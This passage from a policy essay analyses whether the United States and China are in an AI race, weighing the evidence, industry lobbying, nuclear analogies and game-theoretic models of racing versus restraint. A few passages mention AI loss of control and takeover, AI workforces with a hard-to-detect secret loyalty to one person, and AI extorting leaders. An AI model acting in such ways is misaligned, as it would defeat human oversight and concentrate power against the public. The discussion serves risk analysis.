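Beijing has also refused to slow down. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development while keeping "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American appeals to slow down as "fearmongering" from a Cold War playbook. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese government regards the idea as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. Amodei's wording lends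 some support to that reading. A country that is behind has reason to reject a slowdown that would preserve its rival's lead, whether or not it is racing to superintelligence. President Trump also rejected the idea.

This evidence is much stronger for competition and ambition than for a state-led sprint to superintelligence. But looking only for a state-led sprint may be too narrow. The American government is not running one either, yet American companies are racing each other to AGI. If Z.AI and its competitors get enough chips, they could do the same without any order from Beijing. Americans could reasonably fear that outcome, but their argument would differ from the Commission's and would not call for a Manhattan Project.

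### Who gains from the story

In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The New Yorker first reported the episode. Transformer retells it in an article drawn largely from *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues on how technology companies have used the China race.

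Technology companies have invoked competition with China for many purposes. Mark Zuckerberg told senators in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on President Trump's AI plan, using it to support every policy the company wanted, including looser copyright rules. An essay in Lawfare describes lobbyists making the same case against state AI laws in general. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI firms.

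Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The Air Force's missile forecasts are one example. But the AI companies don't all want the same policy. Anthropic cites China as a reason to restrict chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls those restrictions misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. Since people cite the Chinese threat in support of opposite policies, it is probably a persuasive argument in Washington whatever the policy, and a politician who hears it from several companies has not heard several independent assessments of China.

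Self-interest does not make a claim false, and some of these people surely believe what they say. The critics also have commitments. Ó hÉigeartaigh, for example, wants the United States and China to cooperate on AI risk, and China is a more promising partner if it is not racing to superintelligence.

### How far behind China is

VandeHei puts the American lead at about six months, citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. He says most experts he talks to agree, but nobody has a solid way to measure the gap and estimates change with every new model. Researchers at Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that they trail by months or more. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score, and finds China consistently behind and nowhere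 close to catching up. Zhou looks at the rankings of individual models and sees the gap steadily narrowing. Nolan (2025), in *Is China about to win the AI race*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in November 2025 that China was going to win, then that it was "nanoseconds behind", and notes that Huang may have a vested interest.

Most of these estimates are compatible. A model can rank fourth in the world and still be half a year behind if the leaders improve quickly. The rankings leave out stronger models that American laboratories have not released, so the true gap may be wider than the public one. Some of the Chinese progress may come from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Brookings treats this as only a partial explanation, since Chinese laboratories publish real innovations. Distillation would help them follow the leaders closely,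 but not overtake them.

The lead can be much shorter in a particular skill. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic released Mythos, a system that finds security flaws in software. According to the Wall Street Journal, Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.AI said it had.

People who expect China to pull ahead often point to its resources. VandeHei stresses that China has plenty of electricity while American data centres run short. Qian responds that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that power is of little use for AI without advanced chips, where China is far behind. She also questions China's advantage in talent, noting that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. VandeHei agrees with her about chips, so a Chinese sprint to superintelligence would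 face a serious obstacle even if Beijing ordered one.

A better estimate of the American lead might not change many minds. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

### How a belief in a race could start one

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about the dangers of race rhetoric in *An AI race for strategic advantage*. Such rhetoric feeds a security dilemma. Americans who believe that China is racing to superintelligence restrict its access to chips and announce that they intend to win. Chinese leaders conclude that the United States wants dominance and speed up their own work, which gives Americans evidence for a belief that previously lacked it.

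Some of this has happened. American chip controls are one reason Xi has pushed for a self-sufficient AI industry, and Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes controls and responses that are already escalating. The Chinese reaction to Mythos followed the same pattern. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance in AI". A Chinese participant at a meeting there complained that the opening made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

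China had its own reasons to develop AI, and it announced its goal of world leadership five years before the main American chip controls. Softer American rhetoric would not have removed that ambition, though it might still affect whether China races to superintelligence. Stalin ordered his crash programme to build the bomb in response to Hiroshima rather than to anything American leaders said. A dramatic American advance towards superintelligence could prompt a similar programme in China, however carefully Washington described it.

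### What a sprint would look like

In 1941 the Allies had to judge Germany's nuclear programme from its scientific journals, its interest in uranium and heavy water, and the reputation of its physicists. Outsiders know far more about Chinese AI. They can download and test the leading models, read the technical reports, and compare staff numbers and salaries. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025. Data centres are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of power. It would be hard to make an error as big as the missile gap about the models China has released, but easier to make one about its unreleased models, its military work, or Xi's intentions.

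Belfield advises watching spending, computing power and publications for signs of a race. In China, the clearest sign would be the state taking chips from competing companies and putting them into one programme. Other signs would be Beijing dropping its limits on Nvidia imports and buying every chip on offer, or setting a deadline and a budget for AGI. Several laboratories might also stop publishing weights and papers at about the same time. If only one stopped, it might just have decided to charge for its models.

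Chips will not always be such good evidence. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. A country could then race to build it without constructing anything visible by satellite.

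## What each side wants from the technology

States build nuclear weapons to destroy or to threaten. In 1966 the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the bomb changed international politics because it let a state devastate an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Most of the bomb's value to a country therefore lies in the fear it causes in others. The political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea in an essay in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but no country is likely to invade it while it can destroy a few cities in return.

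Companies build most AI, and they build it to sell. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX (which includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI) expect to invest up to $828 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres and chips. By comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defence this fiscal year.

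These companies answer to investors. In the third quarter of 2026, all of them except Microsoft spent more on buildings, equipment and other investments than their operations brought in. On 30 October, partly because of this spending, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 share index lost more than $1 trillion in value. If investors stopped believing that AI would pay, the companies would find it hard to keep spending at this pace. The Air Force faced no such pressure from investors in the 1950s, because nobody expected missiles to earn money.

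Companies may want more than revenue. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that powerful corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects" intended to eventually build superintelligence. A company that expected to succeed could be after something much bigger than next year's sales, but meanwhile it still has to pay for its chips by selling something or persuading investors that it will.

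### A general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that people use across the whole economy. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021), a study of how such technologies change armies, gives three tests. The technology must have great scope for continual improvement. It must have many different uses in many industries, which rules out the screw, since nearly every industry uses screws but only to fasten things. And its full benefits must depend on changes in other technologies. For example, factory owners who just replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

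AI plausibly passes all three tests. Nuclear fission does not, because its military uses were few, chiefly bombs.

Competition over AI need not be zero-sum, because rivals can both gain from the technology. A Chinese hospital that detects cancer earlier takes nothing away from an American one, and American firms can download and use Chinese models. Soviet warheads, by contrast, were of no use to American factories. But governments also care about relative strength. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to turn money into labour, so that a country with more advanced chips could in effect have a larger workforce. A government might therefore be alarmed that a rival was growing richer faster, even if its own country was also growing richer.

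AI's civilian uses make it much harder to give up than nuclear weapons. A government that scraps its warheads loses a way to threaten other countries, but its citizens are no poorer. Giving up AI would mean losing new medicines, cheaper software and whatever economic growth the government had expected from it.

Nuclear technology offers a partial test of this because it had a civilian use too. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. According to Klyman and Piliero, the partners receive fuel for ordinary reactors and agree not to enrich uranium themselves, so they get electricity without the means to make a bomb. Restraint is therefore possible for a technology with a peaceful use, but this arrangement works because power stations do not need bomb-grade fuel. Nuclear power is also only one way to make electricity. Ding and Dafoe class it as dual-use, meaning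 it has civilian and military applications, but not as general-purpose. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche, whereas civilian and military AI are often the same thing.

Most people who want a halt want to stop superintelligence, not all AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a state project to build superintelligence would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, and that the rest of the economy would not depend on it. If so, giving it up would be more like giving up the bomb. This seems right for a government crash programme, but it fits companies' present efforts less well, because they can sell each improvement on the way to superintelligence and use the same chips to train more powerful models and serve customers.

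### What winning would mean

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that America must win the AI race, just as it won the space race. *The Myth of the AI Race*, an article in Foreign Affairs, says this treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner.

In the Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the race has no finish line. The space race ended with a flag on the Moon, but in military AI each country keeps accumulating capabilities, and a rival that falls behind can continue too. For a lasting win, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it continually, or threaten annihilation to force permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians who have any of this in mind should tell the public.

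Leads in AI also tend to shrink as knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but competitors could see that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. According to Anthropic, three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

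Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for making the most advanced chips. These leads depend on enormous factories and unwritten know-how. Since AI runs on advanced chips, an American lead in hardware could outlast any lead in algorithms.

The nuclear race also continued after the first atomic bomb. The American monopoly lasted four years, and the American lead in thermonuclear devices lasted only nine months. The United States would probably have had to start a war to make its monopoly permanent. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed such a war, but no president ordered one. The monopoly had mattered most against Japan, which had no atomic bombs with which to retaliate.

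### The case for a finish line

Some people expect superintelligence to differ from the first atomic bomb because it could also invent later weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a way to "fast-track all future military innovation" and suggest that the only country that had it might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

The argument relies on an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI systems take over AI research and make as much progress each year as people used to make in twenty. A country with a six-month lead would then be ahead by what used to be ten years of progress. If it could turn research into weapons quickly enough, it could use them before its rival caught up.

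Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of success. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country subdue its adversaries without overcoming their nuclear weapons, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would let it overcome their nuclear weapons too. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive advantage, meaning a lead in power so large that not even a nuclear-armed rival could resist the country that held it.

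Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for such an advantage. Superintelligence would have to bring a sudden leap in military power and be able to defeat nuclear retaliation. If the improvement were gradual, other countries could keep up through their own projects, or see the danger coming and interfere in time. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions, without arguing that either will hold, to show that racing would be extremely dangerous even on the assumptions of those who want to race.

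Arbel and Tokson doubt that any leap ahead would last. They note that technologies usually meet diminishing returns, and that AI has improved roughly with the logarithm of the resources used, so each equal step forward requires multiplying those resources. The need for chips, factories and electricity would also slow self-improving AI. They expect rivals to catch up soon after the rivals' own systems begin to improve themselves.

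The logarithmic pattern is less reassuring than it sounds, because it describes what has happened as people trained larger models and may not hold if AI systems were discovering better methods. A temporary lead could also be enough. If a country could disarm its rival within a year, it would not matter that the rival could have caught up in three. Much therefore depends on whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power at all.

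### Whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear weapons

Fearon thinks this is unlikely. To escape retaliation, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed its enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. AI might locate many of them, but thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work at the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse such an attack at full scale. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make an attack harder by using decoys or disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. It could even choose its plans by tossing a coin in private, since even a superintelligent attacker could not predict the result without information about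 it. A cyberattack on the defender's command systems would probably disable them only temporarily.

A missile shield would have to stop weapons that change course unpredictably, and some bombs would not arrive by missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

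Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A country with a weaker army can outbid a stronger one if it cares more. He therefore argues that even enormous economic growth from AI would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

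Fearon's argument is persuasive about a rival that has had time to prepare, but weaker if the leap is sudden. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine sensors that expose submarines anywhere in the ocean, or AI that pinpoints every mobile launcher. A state could respond, but Fearon grants that how quickly and effectively it did so would depend on its politics and organisations. Some of his remedies, such as hiding bombs in foreign cities, would themselves be gravely dangerous. He also admits he has no good answer to AI that could brainwash or extort a rival's leaders and the officers who control its weapons. Brainwashing may be far-fetched, but spies have long used extortion.

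A country could also gain a good deal from AI without getting a decisive advantage. Fearon accepts that better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That gives Americans who worry about Taiwan a reason to want a lead in military AI, but a much weaker reason to sprint to superintelligence.

### Inventing AI and spreading it

If there is no sudden leap, the country that invents the best AI may not gain the most from it. Ding and Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology favours armies that can draw on a broad civilian industry skilled in using it. Their main evidence is electricity. Industry began using dynamos in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing did not come until the 1920s. The US Navy was also slow. It could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a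 threat to their authority on board.

Russia pioneered the use of electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904. Its army sponsored research and trained scientists. But the country had no leading electrical companies and had to import critical parts. When Germany defeated it at Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies there had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also lacked the skills to encrypt their messages properly, so the Germans knew their marching orders. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, was far better at military communications.

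Russia was poorer than Britain, which alone might explain the difference. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare the two countries on submarines, a narrower technology that needed fewer specialists. Russia came much closer to Britain in this area, and its best submarines were as good as any foreign ones.

As they acknowledge, a single historical case cannot establish a general rule. They also suggested in 2021 that, if AI followed electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. That now looks too slow. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones are already reshaping battlefields in Ukraine and the Middle East. Yet Steckler also identifies eight bottlenecks to the spread of AI through the American armed forces, so a gap remains between having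 a technology and using it.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre identify five races between the United States and China, including races to adopt AI in the economy and in national security organisations. They think the United States may have a narrow lead in the race to AGI but is in a far more precarious position in the other four. If they are right, Beijing's plan to use AI across 90 per cent of the economy is a serious way to compete for power, even if China is not racing to superintelligence.

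Electricity may be a poor guide to very advanced AI, though. AI might be able to redesign factories and train workers, which electricity could not do, so the delay between invention and use could become much shorter. Fearon expects people to keep slowing adoption, because the organisations that build and operate a new weapon have to settle thousands of small decisions on which their members disagree. This will probably remain true for some time, but less so as AI takes over more of the work.

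### Power at home

A decisive advantage over foreign armies would also be an advantage over the winner's own citizens. Katzke and Futerman make this point against the claim that America must reach superintelligence first to protect democracy. They agree that a world dominated by a democratic United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia. But the few people who controlled the system, perhaps in one company or in part of the security establishment, could overpower everyone else. Democracy would then depend on their goodwill and competence. A race makes this more likely, because a fast, secret project leaves little room for public oversight.

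The bomb concentrated power too, since one president could order its use. But it did little to help anyone govern a country. Someone who wanted to seize power still needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse. AI could replace many of them. Fearon cites a 2025 study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who warn that the head of an AI project or of a government could create an AI workforce loyal to one person, and that this loyalty could be hard to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues add that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

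A government that could never conquer China might still gain a decisive advantage over its own people, who have no nuclear weapons to deter it. This danger is therefore more plausible than a decisive advantage abroad, and it remains even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons.

A supporter of an American project could reply that its builders should make the AI refuse unconstitutional orders, as a good soldier would. Katzke and Futerman want something similar, but doubt that anyone could work out the rules properly during a race. Their objection is strongest against a single secret project. If several companies have systems of similar strength, each is some check on the others. That is a reason to be wary of merging them into a new Manhattan Project, although keeping them separate leaves them racing one another.

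### The part that is an arms race

Autonomous weapons, and the defences against them, are the clearest case of an arms race in the ordinary sense. Arbel and Tokson report that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Each country has an obvious reason to respond to what the other deploys.

The Pentagon wants to increase its stock of autonomous weapons from thousands to millions. Its fiscal 2027 budget request includes $53.6 billion for drones and related systems, according to Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). Of this, $14.4 billion is for countering other countries' drones, which makes sense only as a response to a rival. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is seeking roughly $50 billion more and plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to start work by October 2027.

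Most of this was still only a request in October 2026. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the additional money was part of a $350 billion package that Congress had not approved, and that the House had proposed only $60 billion, largely for munitions and current conflicts. American requests also cannot show how much China is building in response. Steckler describes China as mobilising its technology and industry to become a world-class military power, so at least the United States has begun an arms race in autonomous weapons, and China likely has too.

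Even if Congress granted both requests in full, the total would be about an eighth of what the five technology companies plan to invest in 2026. If China disarmed, most of the companies' investment would probably continue because they would still be competing for customers, but much of the Pentagon's drone programme would lose its purpose. The pursuit of superintelligence would become part of the arms race if governments used it to seek a decisive advantage over each other, and they could do this with the data centres that the companies are building now.

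## The argument that each side is forced to race

Many people who think superintelligence would be dangerous still want the United States to build it first. They reason that if China is going to build it anyway, holding back would only let a dictatorship get it first. On this view, both countries might be better off if neither built it, but neither can risk being the only one to hold back.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as American technology was in the Gulf War of 1991, when Iraq, with the world's fourth-largest army, lost 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers and the American-led coalition lost 292. He thinks that China, once its leaders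 saw what was at stake, could catch up by building data centres faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. He dismisses a safety treaty as "fanciful" because governments that feared superintelligence would also see that a few months' delay might leave them behind for good, so each would be tempted to break the treaty.

President Trump makes a simpler version of the argument. Rendall and colleagues quote him insisting in 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". They also count his administration among the critics of AI regulation who warn of losing ground to competitors.

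Another advocate, Hunter Ash, argued in 2026 that AI is a worse trap than the bomb. A country can build nuclear weapons and never use them, and its ability to retaliate keeps its enemies from using theirs. Ash sees building AGI as the same act as using it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly succeeds in building it.

The argument rests on five premises:

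- China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does.
- The first country to build it will gain a decisive advantage over every other.
- Coming second is at least as bad as the risks of racing.
- Racing improves America's chances without speeding China up.
- The two countries cannot reach an agreement that either could rely on.

If any of these is false, the argument is much weaker. The evidence that China is racing to superintelligence is weak so far, and a decisive advantage over a prepared nuclear power is doubtful. But someone who thinks both are merely possible could still want to race, because the stakes are so high.

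Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give an example of why a government might feel forced to race. Suppose American leaders are about to build superintelligence and see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If they stop, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and then either lose control or dominate the United States. A government that considers foreign domination as bad as human extinction will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. The example assumes that stopping would not change what China does.

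### Building the bomb and using it

People who say that a country is forced to race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised this game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). In the game, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray.

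*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, applies the game to nuclear arms. Suppose an arsenal costs 1 to build, and a country with the only arsenal can take 2 from its rival. If both countries build, each pays 1 and can take nothing. In each cell of the table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Soviet payoff.

| | Soviet Union refrains | Soviet Union builds |
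|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **United States builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If the Soviet Union refrains, the United States gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If the Soviet Union builds, the United States gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. Building is better either way, and the Soviet Union faces the same payoffs. Both therefore build and get −1, although both would have got 0 if they had both refrained.

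Deciding whether to use the weapons is a different game. If neither country attacks, each gets 0. A country that attacks a peaceful rival gets −2, because the rival can retaliate. But if the rival is going to attack, it is better to attack too, because destroying some of the rival's missiles reduces the loss from −5 to −4. Each country therefore prefers not to attack as long as it expects the other not to.

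Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Either can catch a rabbit alone, so a hunter who doubts that the other will keep waiting for the stag will go after rabbits. A player who is sure that the other will cooperate will also cooperate in a trust dilemma, but would still defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

The essay argues, against Ash, that developing AI is more like using nuclear weapons than building them. If only one country built superintelligence, it could still lose control of the system, and the resulting disaster would harm that country along with everyone else. If such a disaster is likely enough and bad enough, winning the race is worse than having no race.

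### Superintelligence as a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion by considering the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home. Because these dangers also threaten a country that races alone, Katzke and Futerman give mutual restraint by far the highest payoff.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
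| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The American payoff again comes first. Katzke and Futerman swap the two mixed cells, apparently by mistake. With the row player's payoff first, their version would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races, which is not the game they describe.

In this game the United States should restrain itself if China does and race if China races, so its choice depends on how confident it is that China will restrain itself. Let *a* be how much worse a country does by restraining itself than by racing when its rival races, and *b* how much better it does by restraining itself than by racing when its rival is restrained. Restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will restrain itself is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* is 1 and *b* is 8, so the chance only has to be greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude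 that even inspections that are far from perfect could make restraint sensible.

This depends heavily on the small value of *a*. Katzke and Futerman consider a race so dangerous that racing is hardly better than being left behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a race would give the United States a good chance of escaping Chinese domination, so for him *a* would be much larger. If *a* were 100, the United States would have to be about 93 per cent sure that China would hold back before holding back itself. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* is right that the prospect of losing, however bad, can never turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make the necessary trust very hard to establish.

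In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the prisoner's dilemma they think advocates of racing have in mind, and change one payoff at a time. They ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their size.

| Payoff to each country | Both restrain themselves | Racing alone | Restraining oneself alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
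| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first change reflects catastrophic risks that a race would increase, such as AI takeover, misuse and nuclear war. It makes the outcome worse, but each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does. The second reflects doubt about what the winner would gain, since a country might need to be many steps ahead of its rival, not just one, to dominate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. That is strictly true, but racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would race.

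Only the last change makes it a trust dilemma, and it depends on the two countries actively cooperating, for instance by sharing safety research and agreeing on tests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count the catastrophic risks only when both countries race, although a country racing alone could also lose control of its AI. Counting that risk would lower the payoff for racing alone, which might make restraint the better response to restraint, as in a trust dilemma, even without cooperation.

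Katzke and Futerman also assume that governments mainly want to survive and do not seek dominance. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake, and wanted it badly enough, would prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, so it would be in a prisoner's dilemma after all.

### What the RAND model assumes

Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, built a model in which countries may or may not be forced to race. Two countries each choose between a careful pace and a fast one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI and receive *A*, while the other receives a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of building AGI. If only one hurries, the careful country's chance falls below 50%, to *x*. If at least one hurries, both lose *c*, which represents catastrophes such as war or loss of control.

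Hurrying alone therefore adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected prize. If this is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, two outcomes are stable, one in which both are careful and one in which both hurry, and both countries prefer the careful one. Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. Hurrying alone then adds 16.

| Expected payoff to each country | If *c* is 10 | If *c* is 20 |
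|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Hurrying alone | 66 | 56 |
| Being careful alone | 34 | 24 |
| Both hurry | 50 | 40 |

When *c* is 10, a country gains by hurrying whatever its rival does, but when *c* is 20, it does better to be careful if its rival is careful. Despite the title of their report, Abraham and colleagues therefore find a prisoner's dilemma only if the prize for hurrying outweighs the danger that hurrying adds.

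The assumption that someone is certain to build AGI makes this more likely. Katzke and Futerman compare a race with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence, so restraint avoids the whole danger. In the RAND model, restraint only means building AGI more slowly. The countries face any danger that AGI would bring even at a careful pace, whatever they choose. Only the extra danger from haste depends on their choice, and a prize can more easily outweigh that. Someone who believes that nobody can stop AGI should prefer the RAND model, but anyone who thinks that governments could stop it will object that the model leaves out that option.

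Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments see the same prize and the same risks. If only one of them thought the prize was worth the risks, that would be enough to start a race. It would hurry whatever the other did, and the other would then do better to hurry too, however frightened it was.

The cost *c* is also the same in the game whether one country races or both do, so a country whose rival is racing adds no danger by racing too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a second racer might increase the danger. If it increased the danger enough, the game could become chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A country's best response to a rival determined to race would then be to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that the game might become chicken because human extinction may be much worse than domination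 by a rival. Chicken is not reassuring, though, because each side would try to convince the other that it would never hold back.

In a second version of the model, countries choose their pace again in every round, and AGI may arrive in any round. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI seems far away, because what the countries earn in the meantime then matters more. In the example with *c* at 10, suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round. Restraint then lasts if being careful earns at least 0.7 more per round than hurrying alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, being careful has to earn at least 6 more. AI companies make money by selling better models sooner, so at present hurrying probably earns more. A country may still stay careful if it expects its rival to punish haste by hurrying from then on, but this threat also works best when AGI is not expected soon.

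Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND publication, adds that existential risks accumulating over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

### Racing without a reason to race

The United States and its companies can be in a hurry even if hurrying is a mistake. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes between people who are racing and incentives that reward racing. She imagines chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament, so any of them who wants a prize is using the wrong strategy.

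Her other image is of several cities racing to pull wooden horses through their own gates, each trying to finish before its enemies. The horses may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Aneighbouring city's effort is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse for itself.

Grace makes the distinction because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on coordination. Someone may be able to persuade a rival to stop if it is racing by mistake, but persuasion is much less likely to work if racing really is in its interest.

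The people who make a country's decisions may also have different incentives from the country itself. A company can profit from a race that is bad for the country as a whole. One reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that getting superintelligence quickly might make the difference, for an individual leader, between dying of old age and living almost indefinitely. The author doubted that government officials were thinking this way yet, but thought that the heads of AI laboratories might be. People who think this way could be in a real race even if their countries are not.

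### How a rival responds

In the prisoner's dilemma the suspects sit in separate rooms, so neither can react to what the other does. Countries can react, and this can change which choice is better even if the payoffs stay the same. Take the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute to advocates of racing, and suppose that China will certainly race if the United States does. Racing then gives the United States a payoff of 2. Restraint gives it 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races, so restraint is better if the chance of China holding back is more than two in three. That is a lot to expect of a rival, but the argument for racing assumes that China is certain to race.

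Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that restraint by one country would make its rival substantially less likely to race, partly because racing may convince the rival that mutual restraint is impossible.

Aschenbrenner's own forecast suggests that American progress would speed China up. He expects China's leaders to make an extraordinary effort once they see huge leaps in AI's abilities, soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar data centres. An American race would produce most of these. He could answer that these developments are coming anyway, because American companies are competing with one another. Even then, a government programme to go faster would probably alert China sooner.

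American progress can also help China through espionage. In 2024 Aschenbrenner called it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories and warned that it could steal a finished system's weights. If the stolen system could do AI research, China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale whose top level would withstand the best-equipped foreign governments. In 2025 observers generally placed AI companies at level two or three. A stolen model could wipe out much of a lead that had cost the United States hundreds of billions of dollars, though to become an equal China would also need the chips to run the model and the skill to improve it.

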